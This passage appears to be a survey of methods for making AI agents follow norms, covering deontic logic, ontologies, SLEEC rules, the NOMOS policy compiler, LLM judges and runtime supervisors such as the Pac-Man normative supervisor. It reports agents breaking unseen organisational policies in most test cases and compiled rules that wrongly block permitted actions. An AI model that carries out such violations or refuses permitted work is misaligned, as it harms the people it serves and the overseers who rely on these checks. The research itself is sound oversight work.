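In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo gives the example of a tenant, Bill, who must pay his rent. The data show that Bill gave his landlord, Jack, £500. The program can conclude that Bill has paid only if it has a constitutive rule that giving the landlord the value of the rent counts as paying it. Some landlords might accept work such as mowing the lawn instead, which takes another rule, and it is hard to know when the list of such rules is complete.

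### What an ontology adds

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) list its parts in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*: classes, relations between them, properties, and axioms that limit how the other parts can be interpreted. For the assistant, an ontology could state that a medication list is a kind of health data. If R5 then referred to health data instead of the medication list, it would also cover blood test results once someone classed them as health data. An axiom that nobody can be both on the care team and outside it would expose contradictory staff records. The ontology doesn't reveal what is in `tuesday.pdf`, so a person or another program still has to classify the file.

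The engineering association IEEE published a standard of this kind, IEEE 7007-2021, in November 2021. Houghtaling and colleagues call it the first industry standard to introduce a structure of ontologies for robot ethics and related fields. It has five parts:

- The top-level ontology defines basic categories such as agents, events, situations and plans.
- The ontology of norms and ethical principles describes how agents choose plans and whether their actions satisfy the norms of an ethical theory.
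- The data privacy ontology covers personal data, consent and the parties that control or process the data.
- The transparency ontology covers explanations, their audience and the data behind them.
- The violation ontology covers the monitors that detect violations and the process by which people assign responsibility for them. Its axioms rule out assigning responsibility to an autonomous system that acts alone.

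The standard's treatment of consent would improve the home-care norm base. In the formal version of R2, consent(daughter) records only that the patient agreed to something involving her daughter. If she once agreed that her daughter could see her appointment times, a clerk might enter that as consent(daughter), and the assistant would then release the medication list under R2. The standard makes consent a three-place relation. In Houghtaling and colleagues' example, John consents to share his medical record with Hospital X as part of its admission process. An assistant following this pattern would have to store which data the patient agreed to share and with whom.

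The standard contains no norms and does not prescribe how to build a system, so its users have to supply both. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a robot that advises flood rescue teams under two norms: send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and never evacuate people into an unsafe area. The program disables an evacuation if its destination has the property "unsafe". But they assert that an area called "wobegon" has the property "high risk" rather than working out the risk from rainfall or river levels.

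### Moral features as data

*ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) goes further and attaches moral features to events. One module of the ontology records who acted, in what role and with what intention, when and where, whom the action affected, and what its consequences were. Each consequence has a severity, a utility and a duration. The other module holds ethical theories and principles, and links each action to the principles it upholds or violates.

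Their main example is a doctor who means well and prescribes a teenager thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin after dental surgery. The large dose is against policy, but it saves the patient repeat visits. The drug relieves the pain, and the patient becomes addicted. The people modelling the case enter all this, and also enter that the prescription upholds beneficence (doing good) and violates responsibility and nonmaleficence (not doing harm). A rule then computes a total:

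severity × utility × duration + intention + violated principle + upheld principle

Each word stands for a numerical score. If the total is below zero, the rule classes the action as morally wrong, as it does here. As printed, the rule takes one consequence and one principle of each kind at a time, so it never weighs the pain relief against the addiction. One combination with a negative total is enough for the rule to class the action as wrong. Much of the moral judgement is already in the input, which is a bigger problem for a compliance checker. Someone has already decided that the prescription violates nonmaleficence, but a chain of constitutive norms is supposed to derive that kind of conclusion.

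Aijaz and colleagues checked the ontology with a scanner for common design errors, which found none, and a reasoner, which found no contradictions. They also asked it test questions, such as who took part in the event and which principles the doctor violated, and got the expected answers. They modelled two further scenarios. A company's programme for hiring autistic people came out as morally right, and development in the forests of India's Western Ghats came out as morally grey. These checks are good evidence that the ontology is consistent and that people can retrieve what they put in, but weak evidence that its moral verdicts are sound, since the evaluation didn't compare them with people's judgements on new cases.

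### Obligations and conflicts as data

Robaldo aims to run compliance checks directly on data that organisations already hold. He uses RDF, a standard format that breaks information into three-part statements (the email, has recipient, the daughter), and SPARQL, the query language for it. A SPARQL rule searches the data for a pattern and adds a new statement for each match.

*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) represents each act as an object with properties, such as who did it and by what means. A label marks whether the act really took place, is obligatory or is permitted. A real act complies with an obligation if it is of the same kind and has every property that the obligation mentions, with the same values. If John must pay £3, paying £3 in cash complies. The test for violating a prohibition is the same. If John must not pay in cash, any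 cash payment by him is a violation. If the data show that he paid £3 but not how, no violation follows from the rule.

The logic can also represent conflicts that no ranking resolves. Robaldo and Pozzato imagine a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one norm obliges people to leave and another obliges them to stay. Their logic derives both duties and adds a statement that they conflict, meaning that complying with one entails violating the other. Defeasible deontic logic would derive neither duty. Robaldo and Pozzato want future software to report such conflicts to lawmakers, who can then amend the rules.

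Facts can also create a conflict between norms that look compatible. In another of their examples, drivers who park must pay £3 at the meter, and a new law forbids paying in cash. Drivers can obey both rules by paying with a card, except in Sketty, where the meter takes only cash. The home-care assistant would face the same kind of conflict if its only channel to the ambulance crew were a group chat that the daughter also reads, because R3 outranks R1 for the crew but not for the daughter. Nobody could find that conflict by reading R1 to R5, because it depends on who is in the chat.

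The program detects conflicts only between norms as they apply to particular individuals. To find the conflicts in a rule book, someone has to run simulations with invented people in every relevant combination of circumstances. The 2024 framework also deals only with conflicts between norms that aren't ranked. Robaldo later added rankings and time to the logic and used it to translate a chapter of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

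### Missing facts

RDF follows the open-world assumption, under which any statement missing from the data is unknown. Many databases and logic programs instead follow the closed-world assumption and treat missing statements as false.

Robaldo and Pozzato show how demanding the open reading can be. If John had to pay £3 and the data contain no payment, this does not prove that he failed to pay. The police would have to rule out a payment in cash, by card and by every other means. Many laws therefore put the burden of proof on the person under the obligation, who counts as having broken the rule unless he can show that he complied. For prohibitions, the presumption of innocence means that a person counts as having complied unless there is evidence of a violation. Both conventions treat an unrecorded act as one that did not happen.

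The email depends on a similar choice, because the records don't show that the patient consented. Discarding R2 for that reason assumes that the patient didn't consent, which is a sensible default. If the patient did consent and nobody recorded it, the daughter has to wait a little, whereas a disclosure can't be undone.

The same default is dangerous for other conditions. R5 applies only if the daughter is outside the care team. If the staff records do not mention her and the checker treats outside(daughter) as false, R5 does not apply and the email goes out. It would be safer to store who is on the team and count everyone else as outside. Under R3, if nobody has logged the emergency by the time the ambulance crew arrives, the checker treats the emergency condition as false and the crew does not get the list. Designers therefore have to choose a default for each condition by asking which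 mistake would do more damage.

Leaving the question open gives the checker a third possible answer. Answer set programming can express it, because it distinguishes the minus sign (definitely false) from `not` (no evidence). Leaving R3 aside, the rules for someone who asks for the list could be:

```
block(X) :- wants_list(X), outside(X), -consent(X).
ask(X)   :- wants_list(X), outside(X), not consent(X), not -consent(X).
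```

The first line blocks the email if the patient has refused. If the records contain neither a yes nor a no, the second line makes the assistant ask her. The assistant has to withhold the email from the daughter in both cases, but in the second it can truthfully tell her that nobody has asked her mother yet. With a plain closed-world rule, it could not tell a refusal from an empty field.

### Violations the agent cannot see

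Asking helps only if something prompts the agent to ask. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which nothing does. In one, a user asks an office assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names, and the assistant shares them all. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay that only managers and the personnel department may see. The department had put it in the folder temporarily.

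Wu and Gong define a policy-invisible violation as an action that the user asked for, that is well-formed and makes sense in the conversation, but that breaks a rule that depends on the organisation's own records, when the responses from the agent's tools contain no information about policy. Nobody is attacking the system, and the user may not know about the rule either.

Their test set, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases with a violation and 60 safe ones, set in an invented organisation with 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three of the contacts are called John Chen, and one of them is an outside lawyer who is no longer active. No file name or folder path reveals a restriction. The violations fall into eight categories, including writing to a contact whose engagement has ended, deleting an email thread that is part of an ongoing legal matter, and summarising a confidential report for an outside partner.

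Wu and Gong ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 cases, with instructions that encouraged the models to carry out the task. People reviewed all 600 runs. Each model committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases (90 to 98 per cent). The models also made errors in 2 to 8 of the 60 safe cases, so they were not accepting every task.

The researchers then tested a checker called Sentinel, which models the organisation as a graph of people, documents, projects and groups, with the attributes that the agent cannot see. For each outgoing action, Sentinel copies the graph, adds the action's effects to the copy, and tests the result against seven conditions, one of which concerns whether restricted data would reach someone who is not allowed to have it. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Its verdicts were correct in 93.0 per cent of runs, against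 68.8 per cent for a filter that checked only the content.

Part of that gap comes from the design of the test. Wu and Gong removed the clues a content filter relies on and gave Sentinel the records that decide the cases. They present the result as what is possible under favourable conditions, and a real organisation's records would have gaps and mistakes. Still, the test supports their view that these agents often fail because they lack facts, not reasoning ability. A more capable model would not know about the pay guidance either, though it might learn to ask before sharing a whole folder.

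Sentinel also deals with a kind of leak that R5 misses. Suppose the assistant opens the medication list and later writes to the daughter that her mother is drowsy because of her new heart tablets. R5 as written does not apply, because the assistant has not sent the list. Sentinel tracks every document the agent has read in a session and treats each later email as carrying data from all of them, so it would catch the remark about the tablets. For the same reason, it would apparently also flag a note about visiting hours if the assistant had opened the list earlier in the session.

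### Vague terms

Even complete records would not be enough for the assistant to determine what counts as an emergency. For example, if the patient has fallen and cannot get up but insists that she is fine, the assistant could know every detail of the fall and still not know whether R3 applies.

"Harm" is even harder to connect to facts. Houghtaling and colleagues mention a care robot that fails to dispense medicine on time, which a human operator might judge to violate the norm against doing harm. They also mention a home-care agent that accepts an elderly person's refusal to take medicine, with autonomy as its justification. Both patients miss a dose, and the standard has terms to describe both cases, but the people who apply it have to decide whether the second patient has come to harm and whether her choice justifies it.

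A designer can replace a vague term with a threshold. Neufeld's rule, for example, counts moving within one metre of another object as unsafe. This makes the check predictable, but the designer has to decide what the term covers in advance, perhaps years before a patient falls and without knowing the patient.

A norm base can also rely on a decision that somebody else makes anyway. This works well for R3 because the rule concerns only the ambulance crew. The norm base could define an emergency as existing once the ambulance service has sent a crew. A trained dispatcher then decides, and the assistant only has to look up the result. Usually, no official makes a comparable decision about "harm."

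Designers can write rules for the clear cases and have the agent ask a question in the cases between them. Unconsciousness counts as an emergency and a lost pair of glasses does not, while a fall without obvious injury prompts a question. The middle category needs to be fairly wide. ApplE has a category for morally grey actions, but an action fits it only if its good and bad features balance exactly and the intention is neutral. Aijaz and colleagues concede that this may be too rigid, because it can exclude cases where one side is only slightly better. For difficult cases they suggest adding a learning model or a program that compares the case with earlier ones. That might help, although a learned boundary still reflects the judgements of whoever labelled the examples.

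It also matters whom the assistant asks. The patient should say whether she consents, but after a blow to the head she may not be able to judge whether she needs an ambulance. The norm base could name someone to ask about each vague term, such as the nurse on duty, and store the answer as a fact under that person's name. The assistant also needs a default in case that person doesn't answer in time. If an ambulance crew is already at the door, the better default is probably to treat the fall as an emergency. If it isn't one, the patient loses some privacy, but withholding the list could lead the crew to give her a drug that interacts dangerously with those she already takes.

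## Turning written rules into checkable ones

R1 to R5 are short and were written for a program to apply. Most of the rules an agent has to follow come from laws, professional codes and company policies, which were written for people. To make such a text checkable, someone has to choose which parts to translate, find the exceptions its authors assumed without stating, and decide what happens in cases the text doesn't settle.

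### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student working with the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The researchers chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no court rulings had yet complicated it.

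Each rule in the program has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time. In the notation of answer set programming, a first version would be:

```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X,D), act_in_force(D),
              parent(Z,X), citizen_or_settled(Z,D).
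```

Later sections kept showing that earlier rules were incomplete. Section 1(3) lets some people register if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record which subsection each person's citizenship came from. Under the Act, a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and section 47 makes a child legitimate if the parents marry after the birth. "Parent" therefore had to become "parent on a given date", which affected every rule that mentioned parents.

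The clause on abandoned babies is easy to reverse by accident. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A literal translation makes the baby a citizen if it is *not* the case that its parents do *not* qualify. If the program treats each "not" as "there is no evidence that", the lack of evidence that the unknown parents qualify counts as proof that they don't, and the program denies citizenship to the babies the clause protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by treating the parents as not qualifying only if both are known and neither qualifies.

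The Act also gives no date on which these babies become citizens, so the translators chose the date of birth for most of them and the date of discovery for abandoned ones. It does not cover an abandoned baby whose parents later turn up and do not qualify. In the program, such a baby stops being a citizen as soon as someone enters the new facts, which the drafters do not seem to have considered.

Sergot and colleagues translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules. Only about 150 of these, on acquiring citizenship, ran on the small computer available. They tested the program on a limited number of real and invented people. They left out offences, amendments to other laws, and some decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. When a term is vague, the program gives a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." Almost everything they translated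 is a constitutive norm, which defines who counts as a citizen. Without the offences, the program contained very little that anyone could violate, so a compliance checker would also need rules that people can break.

### An exception nobody wrote down

The home-care rules have similar gaps. Suppose the patient asks the assistant to email her a copy of her medication list. She isn't on the care team, so R5 classes the email as disclosure and R1 forbids it. R2 doesn't help, because the records contain no consent to disclose the patient's information to herself. A nurse would make this exception without a written rule. A one-line defeater that lifts the ban when the recipient is the patient would add it to the rules, but somebody has to think of the case first.

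R2 also leaves open whether consent expires. In the formal version, consent lasts until someone deletes the fact consent(daughter), so a signature from years ago would still allow today's list to be released. A person reading R2 might notice the gap and ask about it, but the reasoner cannot tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

### SLEEC rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such cases before anyone builds the system. It uses SLEEC rules, named after the initials of the five adjectives in the title. Under a SLEEC rule, *when* a certain event happens, *then* the agent must respond in a certain way, *unless* a condition holds, in which case it must respond differently or the rule does not apply. The conditions refer to measures, which are values the agent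 can look up when needed.

Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and future users write the rules together. They start from a list of what the agent can do and choose the relevant principles. Then they replace each principle with something the agent can detect. For a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, they replace autonomy with assent, because the robot can recognise a spoken yes or no. Finally, they work out how each of the robot's abilities should serve these principles. Sometimes a rule requires an ability that the robot lacks, and the designers have to add it. If they can't find a workable combination of abilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a good outcome.

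R1 to R3 fit into one SLEEC rule, with one line for each:

```
when ListRequested then not SendList
unless patientConsents
unless (emergency and crewAsks) then SendList
```

The second line has no response of its own, so it only lifts the ban, like the defeater in the earlier version of R2. If both conditions hold, the later one takes precedence, so the order of the lines replaces the ranking of R3 above R1.

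The SLEEC form requires a triggering event, and R1 had none. With ListRequested as the trigger, the rule no longer covers a list the assistant sends without being asked, for instance in a weekly summary for the family. A trigger such as "the assistant has drafted a message" would restore most of R1's scope.

### Checking the rules against each other

SLEEC tools translate the rules into a formal language and search them for defects. One toolkit, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs and takes their deadlines into account. Two rules conflict if no agent could always obey both. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that examines all the rules at once. This tool also looks for redundant rules, using a test described in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024). It negates one rule and searches for a situation in which the negation and all the other rules hold.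 If there is none, the negated rule is redundant because the others already imply it.

In Calinescu and colleagues' home robot example, one rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call for four minutes. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The deadline for the fire call passes while the robot is still banned from calling. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can obey it and still call in time. But the robot may then wait up to a minute before reporting a possible fire, so an explicit exception for smoke would be better.

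The LEGOS tool found a more serious fault. The rule stopped the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, who can't assent. The repaired rule requires assent only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?"

Some conflicts between rules arise only in particular situations. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's consent changes to allow only partial tracking while a monitoring system is following her outdoors. One rule then requires the system to stop tracking her, and another requires it to continue.

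The tool can detect rules that are too strict, or too weak to prevent harm, only by comparing them with purposes and concerns that people have entered. It found the fault in the case of the unconscious person because the robot's stated purpose included getting help after a fall. If nobody enters "the patient can obtain her own list", the tool will find nothing wrong with R1. Experts also have to understand the tools' reports, but according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), people without technical training find SLEEC counterexamples hard to interpret.

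### Enforcing SLEEC rules on a running robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) apply nine SLEEC rules to a robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, turns the rules into an abstract state machine, a formal model that a program can execute directly. A separate enforcer reads the robot's sensor data, works out which rules apply, and passes the resulting duties to the robot's task manager, which carries them out instead of what it had planned. Operators can load revised rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot and report a negligible delay.

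De Sanctis and colleagues appear to read "unless" differently from Calinescu and colleagues, so that a later clause counts only if all the earlier ones hold. One of their rules has the robot show the next exercise after a minute's rest unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it stops the session and alerts a nurse. If a patient completes every repetition and then feels unwell, the first "unless" clause doesn't hold, so the robot ignores the later ones and shows the next exercise. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software.

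The home-care rule would fail under this reading. If an unconscious patient had not consented, the emergency line would never take effect and the ambulance crew would not get the list. The author would have to write R3 as a separate rule and put consent and emergency side by side in a single exception to R1. The rehabilitation robot's rule on medical data allows sharing unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is unauthorised, and has no exception for emergencies.

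### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Translating rules by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to do most of it. The NOMOS compiler turns a company's written policy into rules that allow or block an AI agent's use of software tools, such as one that cancels a booking. Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a tool while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a tool until its condition is true. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition blocks the action and a prohibition allows it, so NOMOS favours preconditions for rules that require confirmation or authorisation.

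The compiler works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when …", using conditions from a fixed list that people have prepared. It does this five times.
3. A program checks every proposal, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, drops those without majority support across the five runs, and merges duplicates.
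4. A program writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

The third step compares the names in each rule with the available tools and their inputs, and with two tables that people have also prepared. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the inputs each condition needs. This step uses neither a theorem prover nor a language model.

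These simple comparisons caught serious errors. A retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers first, and the model proposed blocking every tool until it had done so. This would have blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS exempted those two tools from the rule. A home-care rule to get the patient's approval before sending any message would have the same fault, since it would block the message asking for approval.

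When the model turned an airline policy into rules, it required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before using any of eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission just to look up a flight's status. NOMOS limited this requirement to tools that change something. It also rejected rules that required authentication, because the airline system has no tool for it.

The airline policy yielded 79 proposals and 10 final rules, and the retail policy 53 proposals and 5 final rules. Merging duplicates accounts for most of the reduction, but 37 per cent of the airline proposals and 13 per cent of the retail ones had structural faults. When Yu and colleagues compiled a separate batch of proposals with the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

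They then tested the rules on simulated customer-service tasks. The violation rates below are shares of the actions that changed a booking or an order.

| Domain | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS | Tasks completed without NOMOS | Tasks completed with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. It also made a third as many changes as before, because NOMOS refused 226 attempts. The airline's starting rate of 66.3 per cent depends partly on interpretation. It falls to 36.8 per cent if a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, while the rate with NOMOS stays at 2.6 per cent.

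Yu and colleagues measured violations with rules they wrote by hand, so the figures cover only the clauses in those rules. The compiler also missed some sections, as its model proposed nothing for two of the eight airline sections and four of the twelve retail sections. More than half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had not translated, one of them about which card should receive a refund.

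### A language model as judge

A designer can have a language model judge each case instead of compiling the rules into code. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built such a checker for company loans at Erste Bank. The model first extracts rules, in ordinary prose, from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy. It then checks each application against each rule and gives a verdict with reasons. The verdict can be "compliant" or "non-compliant", but the model can also report missing information, request a manual review, or identify a policy exception, which is a permitted departure from the policy that staff must document.

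The extraction was stable, with 33 of the 37 distinct rules appearing in all five runs. Voboril kept 36 rules and applied them to 11 real applications, for a total of 396 checks. The model found 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions. In one miss, it identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned it. In the other, it failed to determine whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. The model also found problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral.

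Some of the model's alarms were false, and Voboril reports that it tends to flag too much. She did not count how many of its 79 verdicts of non-compliance or policy exception were wrong, because checking every finding would have taken too much expert time. A checker that flagged everything would have found all 13 known exceptions, so finding 11 of them does not by itself show how much work the system would save.

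A judge of this kind can apply rules that would be hard to reduce to a fixed list of conditions. For example, it correctly found significant gaps in one application's financial analysis. It is less reliable on plain facts. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to audit their violation counts, it wrongly classified four bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window.

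They also compared the two approaches on the airline tasks by having a language model judge every proposed change. The agent completed about as many tasks as with NOMOS (47.2 against 47.6 per cent), but the runs took 74 per cent longer on average and needed 347 extra model calls. NOMOS reaches a decision in microseconds. When a smaller local model did the judging, the agent was significantly worse at completing a task in all five attempts.

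### What a proof covers

Some policy compilers offer stronger guarantees than NOMOS. VeriGuard, by Yu and colleagues, generates code from a policy and proves that the code meets a formal contract. In *interwhen*, by Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The model then writes a checking program and a proof that the program's verdicts always agree with the specification. People need to review only the specification, because the proof shows that the program follows it.

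A formally verified rule can still be wrong. Suppose the specification for the home-care assistant defines disclosure as sending the list to anyone outside the care team, as R5 does. A proof could establish that the checker blocks every such message unless an exception applies. The assistant could still read the list aloud to the daughter, and it would still refuse to send the patient her own list. Both mistakes are in the specification, so a checker proven to follow it will repeat them. Bhat and colleagues add that a language model sometimes has to extract the facts for a check and can get them wrong.

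Like proofs, NOMOS's structural checks can miss a mistake in translating a policy into a rule. One telecom policy requires agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are allowed. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without NOMOS. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

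Replaying old conversations works less well for rare cases. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks every use of the tool for changing flights, but the policy allows these passengers to upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 of the refusals that Yu and colleagues compared. The researchers discovered the error only when a language model judged a sample of refusals against the full policy and they examined the disputed ones. They found four wrongly refused upgrades, and in one case the language model had misread the sentence in the same way.

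Sergot and colleagues had already pointed out that a programmer can rigorously derive a program from its specification, but nobody can justify the specification itself in the same way. They kept their rules close to the structure of the Act so that a reader could compare the two. A nurse would be a good reader for the home-care rules, and she would not need to know any logic if someone showed her how the assistant would handle a week of ordinary requests, including the patient's request for her own list.

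## Checking a proposed action before it is taken

Once a nurse has read and corrected the home-care rules, the assistant can apply them whenever it is about to act. Designers can build the check either as a filter, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or as a veto, which stops the action it has chosen if that action would break a rule. Neufeld and colleagues built their normative supervisor as a filter.

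### The steps of the check

The supervisor repeats the same procedure each time the agent is about to act:

1. List the actions the agent could take now.
2. Translate the current situation into facts.
3. Add the constitutive norms that apply in this situation.
4. Derive the obligations and prohibitions in force.
5. Discard every forbidden action. If one of the actions is obligatory, keep only that one.
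6. Let the agent choose among the remaining actions by its usual standard.

If step 5 leaves nothing, the supervisor looks for the least bad action instead.

Suppose the daughter has asked for the medication list, and the assistant can email it to her, ask the patient for consent, or do nothing. It ranks actions by how fast they settle a request, so the email comes first and doing nothing comes last. The reasoner derives the ban on the email but no ban on the other two actions. The filter removes the email, and the assistant asks the patient because that is the highest-ranked action left, so nobody has to write a rule telling it to ask.

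The current situation doesn't always contain enough information to check an action, so Neufeld and colleagues let some facts persist from one check to the next, such as that the agent has already broken a rule. R4 needs a record of this kind.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is an early design that works by veto. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed it for autonomous weapons, where it intercepted commands from the system that planned attacks. If a command involved lethal force, the governor collected evidence about the situation in logical form and tested it against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed the command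 if the attack broke any prohibition or failed to meet any obligation. If the attack passed, the governor searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

Arkin's group tested the governor on scenarios and gave it the relevant information in advance. They acknowledged assuming that a weapon could identify its targets accurately in the confusion of war. The tests therefore show how the governor reasons from given facts, but not whether a weapon could establish those facts in battle. According to Dennis and Fisher, the case studies for the other systems they surveyed had the same limitation, because the designers either used very simple methods to establish the facts or supplied them directly.

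Arkin later adapted the design to conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss non-verbal cues, and the relationship and the care can suffer. This governor monitors the conversation for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, instead of vetoing a robot's plans. It intervenes with a remark or a gesture only when the rules call for it.

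### From "do not eat ghosts" to "do not move north"

Neufeld and colleagues tested their supervisor on a larger version of Pac-Man than the one-ghost game described earlier. The maze has 20 by 11 cells and 97 food pellets, and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander through it at random. Each food pellet earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1. Eating all the food wins the game and earns another 500 points, while running into a ghost loses it. Eating either of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" variant, the norm base forbids eating ghosts.

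The supervisor receives the positions of the player and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves, which are north, south, east, west and stop. Eating is not one of the moves, so constitutive norms have to connect the ban to them. Suppose the player is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. Slightly simplified, the relevant rules are:

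```
Vegan:                            ⇒O  ¬eat(ghost)
Range:  pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5)   →C  northRange(ghost)
North:  scared(ghost), northRange(ghost),
        O¬eat(ghost)              ⇒O  ¬north
```

If the player moved north and the ghost moved south, they would meet in the cell between them, so the second rule classifies the ghost as in range to the north. Since the ghost is scared and the ban on eating is in force, the third rule forbids moving north. This rule has the same form as R5b, which turns the ban on disclosure into a ban on sending. The ghost might move away instead, but the supervisor treats any move that could lead to eating a ghost as if it would.

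Two translators connect the theorem prover to the rest of the system. At every step, the front-end translator turns data from the game into facts, leaving out the food pellets because no norm mentions them. The back-end translator turns the norm base into rules, so designers can replace the norm base without retraining the player. It creates range rules only for the current positions, so the set of facts and rules rarely contained more than 50 rules. In the home-care assistant, the front end would turn a request to the mail program into `send(daughter)`, and the back end would supply the formal versions of R1 to R5.

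The chain can also start from a much more abstract norm. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) replaced the vegan rule in the one-ghost game with a duty to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The player behaved the same way as under the vegan rule. Those two norms supplied all the practical content of "benevolent", so a critic who disagreed with the player's version of benevolence would have to change them.

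### Results over 1,000 games

Neufeld and colleagues used two players, each trained on 250 games. The "hungry" player learned to chase scared ghosts for the points. The "safe" player's training did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so this player learned to avoid both. The researchers tested each player over 1,000 games without the supervisor and 1,000 with it.

| Player | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
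|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | no | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | yes | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | no | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | yes | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The supervisor prevented about 97 per cent of the hungry player's violations and barely changed how often it won. The player's average score fell by 398 points. About 340 of those points would have come from ghosts it no longer ate, so most of the loss came from following the rule itself.

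Even with the supervisor, the hungry player ate about twice as many ghosts as the safe one, 43 versus 20 in 1,000 games. Neufeld traced all the remaining violations in the vegan games to positions where every available move was forbidden. A player that seeks out scared ghosts probably gets into such positions more often. The supervisor cannot prevent this because it checks one move at a time and does not influence the player's plans.

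The supervisor's advantages are that people can change its rules without retraining the player and can look up which rule excluded a move. The violation rate alone is not a strong argument for the supervisor, because a player that Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier trained to follow the vegan rule ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, about as few as the supervised players.

In an early test of the "vegetarian" variant, which forbids eating the blue ghost but no other, the player ate the blue ghost when the two reached a power pellet at the same time. The supervisor had allowed the move because the ghost was not yet scared when the move was checked. The same accident happened in the one-ghost game.

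Reasoning took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most, on an ordinary laptop. Nobody would notice that delay in an email.

### The answer-set version

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with an answer set solver and kept the existing software that connected it to the game. They trained the player on 250 games and tested it over 1,000. Their published comparison for the vegetarian variant uses unequal conditions, because its figures for the original supervisor come from a preliminary test of 100 games with a player trained on only 100. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues first reported that test in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and the later article repeats it alongside a full run of 1,000 games. The table below includes both.

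| Variant | Checker | Test games | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
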